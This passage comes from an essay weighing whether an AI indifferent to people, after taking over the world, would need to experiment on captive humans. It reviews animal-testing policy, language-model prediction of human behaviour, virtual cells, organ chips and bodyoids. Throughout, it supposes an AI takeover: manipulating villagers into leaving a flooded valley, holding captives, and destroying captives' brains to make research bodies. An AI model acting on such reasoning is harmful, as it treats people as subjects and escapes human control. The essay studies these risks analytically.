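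The FDA also wanted to save time and money. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, a company typically uses 144 monkeys to develop a monoclonal antibody, a common type of modern drug, and pays up to $50,000 for each monkey. That is at most $7.2 million, or about 1 per cent of the project's total cost of $600 million to $750 million. Time may matter more, since a project can take nine years.

The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), published a year after the roadmap, lists new policies that drop unnecessary six-month monkey studies for such antibodies. Companies can also sometimes replace cancer studies that would have used more than 1,000 animals for one product. Experts quoted in Fierce Biotech's *FDA celebrates progress to end animal testing* still expected that removing animals from drug development in any meaningful way would take a long time. RAPS's *Experts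 say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* adds that it is difficult to get different countries to agree, which matters because a company that sells a drug worldwide has to satisfy all their regulators.

On 21 September 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" throughout its drug regulations. The rule doesn't ban animal studies or change how much evidence a company needs. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) says it should take effect on 4 February 2027 unless serious objections arrive before then. The FDA still considers animal studies useful for harms that involve interactions between several organs. Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026) notes that campaigners had waited nearly four years for the agency to adopt the wording that Congress passed in 2022,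 and supports a further law.

### Britain's strategy

The British government published its own strategy, *Replacing animals in science*, in November 2025. Ethics played a larger part in it. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party had promised to work towards phasing out animal testing. A campaign group complained in Pressat's *Stagnation persists in snail-paced government response* (2025) that the number of procedures had fallen by only 1 per cent in 2024.

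The strategy sets deadlines for laboratories to use only validated substitutes for particular animal tests. In 2025, a year before the deadline for skin and eye irritation tests, the Home Office counted none done on animals to satisfy British rules. Laboratories also met the 2025 target for ending the official rabbit test for substances that cause fever. But they carried out 31 skin allergy tests on mice to meet European requirements, including British rules derived from them.

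The government also wants to stop licensing the forced swim test as a model of depression. Researchers put a mouse in water that it can't escape and time how long it struggles before it floats. Critics object to the distress this causes and question the science, because a floating mouse may only be saving its energy. Laboratories reported 93 forced swims in 2025, 53 of them as part of a memory test.

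Animal procedures in Britain fell by 4 per cent in 2025, to the lowest number since the present law began in 1986. But procedures on dogs rose by 9 per cent and those on primates by 15 per cent, although British law gives both extra protection. Most of these dog and primate procedures were safety tests for regulators. Rules led companies to use dogs despite public sympathy for the animals.

### Which reasons would matter to an AI?

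The officials behind these changes usually gave several reasons at once, so any division between them is a rough judgement:

| Change | Ethics | Law | Cost | Scientific validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of US chimpanzee research | Raised the standard of need | Permits, but only from 2015 | High, because of lifelong care | Poor for HIV; substitutes for most other uses |
| US law of 2022 | A main aim of campaigners | Allowed substitutes without requiring them | A supporting reason | New methods had become available |
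| FDA roadmap, 2025 | A welcome extra benefit | Built on the 2022 law | A main reason | The main reason given |
| British strategy, 2025 | An election promise | Licences and deadlines | Secondary | Substitutes must work first |

An AI that cared about neither animals nor people, and had no laws to obey, would ignore the ethics and law columns. It would still have had reason to give up infecting chimpanzees with HIV, and to drop a monkey study that added months and produced no new information. It would have no reason to stop an experiment just because the subject resembled the AI or because voters disliked it.

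People are also slow to adopt substitutes. Laboratories can make antibodies by growing tumour cells in the bellies of mice, which makes the bellies fill with fluid. The mice suffered severely in 95 per cent of these uses in the EU and Norway in 2023. A method without animals exists, and British laboratories made no antibodies in mice this way in 2025, but EU laboratories used mice for it 35,981 times in 2023, almost all of them in France. An AI without habits or old equipment to protect might switch as soon as the substitute was better, but it would have no reason to switch if the mice were still slightly cheaper.

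The European figures also suggest which questions researchers still use living animals to answer. Between 2018 and 2023, animal tests for eye irritation fell by 60 per cent and those for skin irritation by 30 per cent, while tests for harm to reproduction rose by 44 per cent and those for harm to developing young by 41 per cent. Skin and eyes are comparatively easy to imitate with cells, but pregnancy involves a whole body over a long time. Changes in what regulators ask for may explain some of the rise. Still, if an AI did keep human subjects, it would probably use them to study slow processes that involve the whole body.

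### Differences between laboratory animals and captive people

Most laboratory animals stand in for people. The Commission classified 64 per cent of research uses in 2023 as concerning human biology and disease. Much of this demand exists because it would be unethical to give people the diseases that researchers give mice. An AI indifferent to people would have no patients to cure and no need to spare people by using mice. If it wanted to learn about human bodies, it might still use mice, but only because the experiments were quicker and took fewer resources.

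Another 34 per cent of research uses were in studies about animals themselves. About 86 per cent of these were for work on animal disease, nutrition or welfare. Most of the subjects were fish, so much of this research probably served fish farms. People study salmon closely because people eat salmon, but an AI that had no use for people would lack a similar reason to study them.

Pure curiosity about the animals accounts for only a small share of uses. The closest category, research on animal behaviour and biology, made up about 3 per cent, and some of that must have had practical aims. But that was still about 270,000 uses in a year, so even a minor interest can involve a large number of subjects.

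Scientists have described more than a million animal species, but most never enter a laboratory in any numbers. Mice, rats, rabbits, chickens, zebrafish, sea bass and the salmon family made up 88 per cent of the animals in the European count. Researchers choose animals that breed quickly or that farmers already keep. They learn about most wild animals by watching them, partly because captivity would change the behaviour they want to study. Jane Goodall followed chimpanzees through a forest in Tanzania and discovered in 1960 that they make tools. An AI interested in how people live together would have the same reason to leave people in their towns.

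However, a biologist who finds whales inconvenient to study can often study mice instead. An AI that needed facts about people in particular could use other species only as imperfect stand-ins.

Even research meant to protect animals can hurt them. In 2023, European laboratories used amphibians 1,600 times in severe procedures for the preservation of species, or about 62 per cent of such uses, depending on how one divides the European Commission's figures. An AI that wanted humanity to survive might likewise make some people suffer to learn how to keep the rest alive.

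Researchers also feel some sympathy for their subjects, and the law reflects it. The EU protects primates more strictly than mice because primates are genetically close to people, have complex social lives and can suffer. A British scientist who wants to use a dog or a monkey must show that no other species is suitable. An AI would not be genetically related to people, so it might lack that reason to protect them even if it cared about suffering.

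The treatment of fruit flies is probably the closest thing in science to experiments by an indifferent superior. British law protects vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, but not insects, so the Home Office does not count fruit flies used in experiments. As Alexander remarked, scientists' curiosity about flies seldom benefits the flies. Geneticists breed them in enormous numbers because they are cheap and share many genes with people, and throw away those they don't need. They rarely harm flies without a purpose, but they don't look for substitutes to spare them. Outside the laboratory, people mostly ignore fruit flies because they have little use for the rotting fruit that flies live on, whereas an AI that wanted the Earth's land and sunlight would have a use for the places where people live.

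## Predicting human behaviour from records already made

An AI in control of the world could skip an experiment on people if it could predict the result from existing records. These records include letters, survey answers and the results of many thousands of psychological experiments. Researchers are now testing whether language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can use such records to work out how people would behave in a new experiment.

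### Averages across many people

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants in all. In such an experiment, some participants might read an argument for a policy while others read nothing. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' later answers.

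The researchers gave the materials to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, and prompted it to answer as a representative sample of Americans would. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real treatment effects (1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none). Human forecasters did no better than GPT-4. An enlarged version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, again found a strong correlation, but the model consistently overestimated the size of the effects. Its correlations were lower on a separate set of 15 very large studies, though about as high as those of experts.

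Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested a method for predicting the results of experiments that change something in people's ordinary lives. The method was right about 78 per cent of 276 published experiments, but did worse on those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. On studies left out of the training, the best model's predictions matched the spread of people's answers 36 per cent better than before the training.

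A high correlation across studies can hide large errors. Suppose the AI that wants to flood a valley has three possible announcements. With no announcement, 40 per cent of the people would leave by the deadline. The announcements would raise this by 2, 6 and 10 percentage points, but a model predicts 6, 18 and 30. Each prediction is three times the true effect, so the correlation is 1 and the AI would pick the best announcement. But it would expect 70 per cent of the people to have left by the deadline, when half would still be in the valley.

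Even if the model had predicted the true figure of 50 per cent, its prediction for any one villager would be no better than a coin toss. Averages would be enough for an AI that only had to choose an announcement, but it would have to predict individuals to find the few people likely to wreck its machines.

### Individuals

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model one person's transcript and asked it to answer survey questions as that person. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the company Anthropic. It tests 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion:

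| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

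Researchers often divide a model's score by how consistently people repeat their own answers. By that measure, the simulation built from interviews and surveys scores 92 per cent. Always giving the most common answer would score 75 per cent without any knowledge of the individual, so the interviews and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between that score and people's own consistency.

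A predictor can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Someone who answers "yes" to a question nine times in ten will give the same answer on two occasions only 82 per cent of the time, but a predictor that always says "yes" will be right 90 per cent of the time.

A more skilful model might not predict much better from the same information. A standard statistical method trained on other participants scored 72.6 per cent using people's backgrounds and other survey answers, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5. More of the same information may not help much either, since accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent when Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview. A superintelligence might therefore learn more from different records, such as years of private messages, than from a longer interview.

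Interviews did not help predict how people played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everybody missed by 0.28. When the participants played again two weeks later, their own choices differed by 0.21. The simulated players chose more like people trying to earn as much as possible than the real participants did.

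Other researchers have built "digital twins", which are also models of particular people. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and money. It reports that twins built from this dataset predicted people's answers 87 per cent as accurately as people repeated their own answers when asked again. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, and gave the twins the same questions.

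The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. Random answers scored 0.629, and the same language model scored 0.734 when it knew nothing about the person. For a given question, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.20, so the twins accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no version they tested had a correlation above 0.23. The twins weren't very good at predicting averages either. The researchers estimated that an average taken from the twins was about as accurate as one taken from ten real people.

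Predictions can be equally accurate but differ in how well they correlate with people's real answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people from similar backgrounds who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that know only their backgrounds might answer 3 for both, while twins that know more might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by 1, so both sets are equally accurate, but only the better-informed twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

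Park and colleagues got better results partly because of the questions they asked. Their interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng and colleagues' 19 new studies covered topics such as hiring by algorithm, on which a person's earlier answers may have had little bearing. Park and colleagues confirmed one of the faults that Peng and colleagues had found. A simulation given only a person's background matched the answers of a simulation given no information about her more often than it matched her own. When interviews and survey answers were added, it matched her answers more often than the other simulation's.

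In the most recent and less encouraging test, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with the Twin-2K-500 data. The digital twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Wang and colleagues point out that simulated answers could match the real average and treatment effect even if somebody shuffled them among the participants. Newer models and fuller personal information did not reliably reduce the number of real people a researcher would need to ask.

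### Familiar and unfamiliar experiments

Language models learn from text that includes psychology papers and textbooks, so a model may score well on a test based on a famous experiment by recalling the result instead of predicting it. Researchers call this leakage. For example, the twins in the study by Peng and colleagues showed a strong "default effect" (the tendency to keep whatever option a form has already ticked) in a classic version of the experiment, but not in a new version.

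Leakage does not explain the results for survey experiments. Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. But unpublished studies can still resemble published ones.

An AI could answer a question about the default effect by recalling the published result. Leakage of such results into training data matters here because it makes a model look better at answering new questions than it is.

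Centaur is the best-known attempt to predict behaviour in many kinds of experiment. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychological experiments. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

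The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. The model read what a participant had seen and done so far, then gave a probability to each possible next choice. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person actually made, calculated from the published scores. Psychologists designed each specialised model for a particular kind of task.

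| Test | Centaur | Llama without extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar kind of game with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None tested |

Centaur did best in every row, but some tests differed more from its training data than others. The changed story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the same task. Psych-101 included games with two options and games with more than three, but none with exactly three. Only the logic problems came from a field that the researchers had left out of the training data entirely, and on those Centaur gave people's real answers a probability of only 19 per cent. The researchers also report good results on six other kinds of experiment, including economic games and moral decisions.

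*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced Psych-201, a dataset with 208,021 participants. Centaur's extra training still helped on tasks outside that training. But the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant made it slightly worse at predicting people, and this loss is larger in newer models. Giving the models a participant's age, education, medical diagnosis and similar facts made almost no difference to their predictions of individual choices. An AI could easily avoid the loss from assistant training by keeping a separate model for predicting people.

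In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 models on Psych-101. Size hardly mattered for predicting the behaviour of new people in familiar experiments, and a model less than a hundredth the size of Centaur could match it. But on 18 unfamiliar experiments from Psych-201, larger models did clearly better, and only 3 of the 14 beat the best ordinary language model tested, which had not been trained on Psych-101. Oh and Gobet add that nobody has tested whether such models can predict behaviour in conditions more extreme than those in their training data.

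### Predicting a choice without explaining it

A model can be good at predicting a person's next move without behaving like a person when it acts on its own. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with two slot machines. For 50 rounds, one machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Then the odds swap without warning, and people usually change machines after several more rounds. A crude model that always predicts the person's previous choice will be right in most rounds, because people seldom switch. But if the model plays the game itself, it keeps repeating its first choice, even after the odds swap.

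When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it did not adapt at all. However, they compared Centaur with a simulated learner instead of real players, which weakens the result. They did use human data for another game, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left. Centaur did not show this pattern, although Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike exploration in the same game. In a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training data, a specialised model predicted and imitated people better than Centaur did.

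According to Science (2025), other critics objected that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and had superhuman reaction times. Some suspected that it ignored the experiments and merely continued patterns in a participant's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet tested this on their own models in 27 experiments by keeping the earlier choices, cutting the instructions to a minimum, and replacing what participants had seen and been told with vague words such as "a shape" or "some points". The predictions became worse than chance. Some of that drop may have occurred because the altered text was unlike anything in training, but the result is good evidence that the models had used the experiments' content.

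Predicting a choice from that content is different from explaining it. Oh and Gobet say their models explain nothing about how people choose. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a model of behaviour without cognition, and that the same method could fit almost any data with regular patterns, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) concludes that Centaur's choices resemble people's in a game that tests whether people plan ahead, but that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for the planning that psychological theories propose.

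An AI could make many decisions by predicting people's behaviour without explaining it, just as Seligman and Maier could predict which dogs would jump even though their theory was wrong. The data in Psych-101 come from experiments, so Centaur learned from interventions that researchers had already made and can predict the results of similar ones without anyone running them. Explanations matter more when conditions change, because a model that relies only on people's tendency to repeat their choices cannot predict when they will stop.

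Simulated participants may also help an AI find explanations. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of how people choose by designing experiments and running them on Centaur. Fifty experiments with 25 simulated participants each would have produced about 120,000 choices, and the run took roughly 24 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people, and report that theories from simulated data can carry over to humans. Finding out whether the theories were right still required human experiments, but far fewer than the simulated ones.

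### Where a reason to experiment would remain

People in ordinary situations are already partly predictable, and predicting them takes very few resources. A superintelligence would have much better records than these researchers have. Psych-201 does not track individuals across experiments, and a Twin-2K-500 participant spent under two and a half hours answering the questions used to build her digital twin. An AI that controlled the world's computers could read decades of messages, purchases and medical notes for billions of people. The weak results for today's twins are therefore poor evidence of how well it would do. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that no set of records fully captures a person, but the AI would need only enough information to make its decision.

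Some errors would remain, because people do not always make the same choice twice. Experimenting on a captive would not remove this uncertainty. If a woman accepts an offer half the time, holding her in a laboratory and repeating the offer a hundred times would show how often she accepts, but not what she would do the next time.

The AI could correct other errors by observing a few real people. Statistical methods can combine many model predictions with a small human sample, which is used to estimate the model's error. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, a 2026 preprint, describes simulated answers alone as unreliable and studies this combined approach instead. In the valley, the model's predicted effects were always three times too large. The AI could discover this by trying one announcement on a few hamlets, then correct its predictions for the other two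 announcements. Wang and colleagues warn that small samples often failed to give stable improvements with present twins, so the AI might need a larger sample. But it could get many of these observations from surveys or harmless trials.

Existing records cover many extreme conditions, including famine, solitary confinement, long sea voyages and winters in Antarctica. They don't cover life under a superintelligence, and a model trained on the present world might predict badly how people would behave under one. But people who survived a takeover would be living in those conditions anyway, and the AI could watch them. Within a year it would have more records of human behaviour under its rule than psychologists have collected on any subject.

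That leaves conditions that would never arise unless the AI created them, such as children being raised by machines without any contact with adults, or a town where nobody ever grew old. If the AI had no plan to put people in such conditions, it would usually have no use for knowing how they would behave. The exceptions are motives some writers have suggested, such as curiosity or an interest in what other civilisations might be like. But if it meant to keep a large human population in sealed habitats for centuries, it might well try the arrangement on a few hundred people first, especially if a mistake could ruin something it wanted to preserve.

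Some new conditions, such as a drug nobody has taken or a brain implant, would change the body. A model trained on people's choices in old experiments would help little with these, because the AI would first have to know what the drug or implant did to living tissue.

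## Studying human biology without a living person

An AI could begin studying what a new drug does to the human body without holding anyone captive. It could look for clues in medical records, run a computer model of a cell, or test the drug on cells in a dish, on a donated liver, or on the body of someone who has died. These substitutes are listed roughly from least to most like a living person, and none reproduces everything that happens in one.

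### Medical records and genomes

UK Biobank, a research project, holds health records and genomes for about half a million volunteers. Genomes are especially useful because they contain natural experiments. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene more or less at random, so inheriting a particular variant is like being randomly assigned to a group in a trial. This assignment happens before doctors or diet can influence it.

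In 2006 American researchers reported that 2.6 per cent of the Black participants in a long-running heart study had a variant that disabled one copy of a gene called PCSK9. Those participants had 28 per cent less "bad" cholesterol than the others and 88 per cent less coronary heart disease. Companies later developed drugs that block the gene's protein, and these drugs prevent heart attacks. An AI with the study's records could have predicted the benefit without giving anyone a drug.

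Many drugs do things that no known genetic variant does, so genomes offer no close parallel for them. A variant also acts from conception, while a drug might reach an adult in one large dose. And if a variant kills embryos, adults' medical records won't show its effects.

### Virtual cells

A virtual cell is a computer model that predicts how a cell will respond to a change. Many of these models learn from experiments in which researchers turn one gene up or down and measure the activity of thousands of others. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million possible pairs. No laboratory could test every pair in every type of cell.

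Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with very simple formulas. They used data from human leukaemia cells in which other researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models learned from the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the remaining pairs.

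One of the formulas just adds the effects of the two genes. If *y* stands for the logarithm of another gene's activity, the prediction for genes *A* and *B* together is:

*y*(*A* and *B*) = *y*(*A*) + *y*(*B*) − *y*(neither)

Adding logarithms means multiplying the effects, so if *A* doubles the other gene's activity and *B* triples it, the formula predicts a sixfold rise. All seven models had larger errors than this formula.

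The formula does well because genes seldom interact in surprising ways. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 such interactions among 124,000 possible ones, or about 4 per cent. A model that could find these interactions would be much more useful than one that could only add the effects of single genes, but none of the seven models found them better than a formula that assumes nothing changes.

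The researchers also tested predictions for single genes that were missing from the training data. None of the deep-learning models consistently did better than predicting the average effect of the genes in that data. The best method was a simple linear model trained on experiments on another type of cell. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped only a little. This fits Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing, but the interventions that helped were on cells, not people. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues note that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

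*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a preprint published in reply in October 2025, attributes the earlier result to the scoring. Most genes barely react to any one change, so a formula can have a small average error without identifying the few that do. The preprint compares 13 scoring methods on 14 datasets. On the methods that best separate good predictions from uninformative ones, the deep-learning models beat the averages and linear models, and in some cases the adding formula too. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the dispute as unsettled.

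Newer results give some support to both sides. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods for predicting changes in cells, three of them simple baselines. In cells from unfamiliar donors, all nine methods' predictions had correlations above 0.9 with the real changes, but the methods correctly named only about 17 of the 50 most affected genes. For unfamiliar drugs, two of the methods got the direction of change right for about 81 per cent of the affected genes, but predicted changes less than a third as large as the real ones. An AI choosing a dose would need to know the size of the effect as well as its direction.

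The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, runs an annual contest for such models. In 2025, more than 1,200 teams predicted how human embryonic stem cells would respond when researchers turned down particular genes. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost every model had a larger average error than a simple baseline, though models improved at picking out the affected genes. *How did we get a regression model to the top*, by Turbine, a company that took part, reports that predictions of some effects came close to the reproducibility of laboratory experiments, but that wider generalisation was still unsolved.

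The 2026 contest was harder because teams had to predict how six types of cell would respond without seeing any examples of those cells' responses. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, says its model beat about 1,500 competitors after learning from experiments on more than 200 cell lines. Even a winning model could be too inaccurate to replace the experiment.

Even a perfect virtual cell would model only one cell. It could predict what a drug does to a liver cell, but not how much of the drug reaches the liver or how the patient feels the next day.

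### Cell cultures and organoids

Researchers can directly observe how real cells respond. But cells that multiply indefinitely in a dish are usually cancerous or otherwise altered. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) lists other cells and tissues that are hard or impossible to experiment on directly, including rare cell types, cells that won't multiply outside the body, and tissue whose condition depends on its surroundings.

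An organoid is a small clump of tissue, grown from stem cells, that organises itself into something like a piece of gut, kidney or brain. In 2016, after many babies in Brazil had been born with unusually small heads, researchers infected brain organoids with the Zika virus, which let them study its effects without infecting pregnant women. They found that the virus killed the cells from which neurons develop.

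Brain organoids usually have no working blood vessels to feed the cells in the middle, so they grow only a few millimetres across. They also mature slowly. Researchers at Stanford found that organoids of the cerebral cortex took about nine months to reach patterns of gene activity like those around birth, which is about as long as a real brain takes. Present organoids have no body or senses, and most researchers doubt that they feel anything, but that would be harder to assume about an organoid that worked more like a whole brain.

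### Organ chips

An organ chip is a small piece of clear plastic with channels that researchers line with living human cells. A pump moves fluid past the cells, much as blood flows through an organ.

In *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (2022), Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues used 870 liver chips to test 27 drugs with known effects on patients. The chips identified 87 per cent of the drugs that damage the liver and did not flag any of the safe ones as harmful. Many of the harmful drugs had looked safe enough in animals to reach patients, so the chips detected toxicity that animal tests had missed.

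Many of the researchers worked for Emulate, the company that makes the chips. Only a few of the 27 drugs were harmless, so the lack of false alarms is weak evidence. *A proof-of-concept study poised to remodel the drug development process*, an approving commentary, notes that the cells came from three donors. Three people are too few to represent rare reactions, which are a common reason for withdrawing a drug after approval. In 2024 the FDA accepted the chip into a programme for evaluating new methods, which is a step towards official use but not an endorsement of its accuracy.

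A liver chip also leaves out the rest of the body. Bacteria in the gut may change a drug before it reaches the liver, or the immune system may attack liver cells that the drug has altered. Harvard researchers reported in 2020 that they had linked eight kinds of organ chip and kept them working for three weeks. Linked chips reproduce some of the interactions between organs, but someone has to choose which organs to include and might leave out one that affects the result.

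### Donated tissue and bodies

Donated organs have the full structure that chips lack. Researchers in Zurich have kept human livers alive outside the body for a week by pumping blood through them. Such an organ can show how a drug spreads through real tissue, but only while the organ lasts.

A whole body can last longer if machines keep the heart and lungs working after the brain has died. In 2023, surgeons in New York put a pig's kidney into the body of a brain-dead man, with his family's consent, and watched it for 61 days. The man could no longer feel anything, but his immune system and circulation still worked, so the surgeons could see how a human body would respond to the organ.

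A brain-dead person's body is probably the closest present substitute for a living person. It cannot be used to study thought, emotion or ordinary behaviour, and it gradually loses control of its temperature and hormones, so doctors have to regulate them. Few families donate a body for such studies. But an AI with captives could make more of these bodies by destroying people's brains, which would kill the captives but leave subjects that could not suffer during the experiments.

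### Bodyoids

*Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine* (Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi, 2025) proposes growing human bodies that could never be conscious or perceive anything. These "bodyoids" could be used for research and as a source of organs for transplant. The idea combines stem cells, artificial wombs and genetic changes that stop most of the brain from developing.

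Nobody can make a bodyoid yet, as its proposers concede. Babies born without most of their brain (anencephaly) usually die within hours or days, which suggests that keeping a bodyoid alive would be difficult. *A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow 'Organ Sacks' to Replace Animal Testing* (Mullin, 2026) describes R3 Bio, a company that hopes to start with animal organs grown together without a brain and make human versions later. Henry Greely, one of the three proposers of bodyoids, told Wired it was "highly possible that none of this will ever work".

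If bodyoids worked, they could answer many questions about whole bodies. But they would be no use for studying pain, sleep, memory or the effects of stress, which all involve the brain. They would also take years to grow to adult size unless somebody found a way to speed up human growth, and an adult body that grew quickly might not age or heal like an ordinary one.

Charlesworth and colleagues want bodyoids in order to spare people and animals, a benefit that would not matter to an indifferent AI. A bodyoid would not resist or try to escape, but it would need machines to do what the brain does for an ordinary captive's body.

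### What drug trials show about substitutes

Companies test a drug on several of these substitutes, and usually on animals, before they give it to people. The trials that follow are a rough measure of how much the earlier tests missed. BIO, an American trade association, published these success rates for 2011 to 2020:

| Stage | Main question | Share that go on to the next stage or win approval |
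|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to help patients? | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does it help in a large trial? | 58% |
| Regulator's review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91% |

Multiplying the four rates gives an overall success rate of about 8 per cent, in line with the usual estimate that more than 90 per cent of drugs fail. Companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons, so that estimate overstates the scientific failures. Drugs fail most often in phase 2, when many first have to work in sick people. Current substitutes for living people seem worse at predicting whether a drug will cure someone than whether a person can tolerate it. That weakness would hinder an AI less if it had no interest in curing people.

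Animal and cell tests can miss dangerous effects. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers took an experimental antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that had been safe in monkeys. Within hours their immune systems overreacted, and all six needed intensive care. Tests on human blood cells had not revealed the danger either. Researchers later found that certain immune cells in monkeys lack the molecule the antibody acts on, and that human cells in a dish react strongly when the antibody is fixed to a surface instead of loose in the liquid.

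So the right test on cells could have predicted the disaster, but nobody knew which test was right until the drug had harmed people. An AI could learn from that case and from the records of thousands of other failed trials, but it would have no such records to guide it on a kind of drug that nobody had tried.

### An AI that directs a laboratory

In 2025 the AI company OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5, a language model released that August, to a robotic laboratory in Boston. GPT-5 designed the experiments, robots ran most of them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

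The aim was to make protein cheaply without living cells. Technicians break open *E. coli* bacteria, and the contents keep making protein if given DNA instructions and the right chemicals. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested about 30,000 recipes by one of the paper's counts and 36,000 by another. The best recipe made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier result, from another laboratory.

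People wrote the instructions for the robots, prepared the chemicals and loaded the machines. Halfway through, they also supplied better DNA and a better bacterial extract. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the earlier record. Results then improved sharply, but so much had changed at once that it is hard to tell how much GPT-5 contributed. When the researchers tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins, the more sensitive of two tests detected nine.

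GPT-5 had learned a lot of chemistry from text, but it could not work out the best recipe by reasoning alone. Recipes with a moderate amount of potassium phosphate worked well, while those without it made very little protein and those with a lot made almost none. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) concludes that "ultimately biology still requires testing and iteration". A more capable AI might need fewer tests, but it would have little reason to skip them when they were this easy to run. The experiments used only bacterial extract, which cannot suffer.

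### A compound and the developing brain

Some questions about people are much harder to study in a dish, such as whether a new compound taken during pregnancy would lower the child's intelligence.

Doctors learned about one such compound from children. Valproate, an epilepsy drug, had been on sale since the 1960s. In 2013 American and British researchers reported that six-year-olds whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy had an average IQ of 97. The averages for three other epilepsy drugs were between 105 and 108. The children had to be old enough to take the tests, and for a new compound there would be no such children. This is what the substitutes could offer instead:

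| Substitute | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Records and genomes | Effects of similar drugs, or of variants in the genes it acts on | Anything peculiar to the new compound |
| Virtual cell | Which genes might change in a young neuron | Whether the changed neurons still form a working brain |
| Brain organoid | Whether young neurons die or grow in the wrong places | Learning, speech and the mother's body |
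| Linked chips of liver and placenta | How much of the compound reaches the fetus | What that amount does over nine months |
| Brain-dead adult body | How an adult breaks the compound down | Any effect on a growing child |
| Bodyoid | Harm to the child's other organs | The brain, which it lacks by design |

The substitutes are much better at revealing severe harm than at ruling out slight harm. If the compound killed most of the neurons in an organoid at a dose likely to reach a fetus, the AI could stop testing and avoid the compound. But even if the AI combined the results of every test and found no harm, the compound could still lower a child's IQ by a few points.

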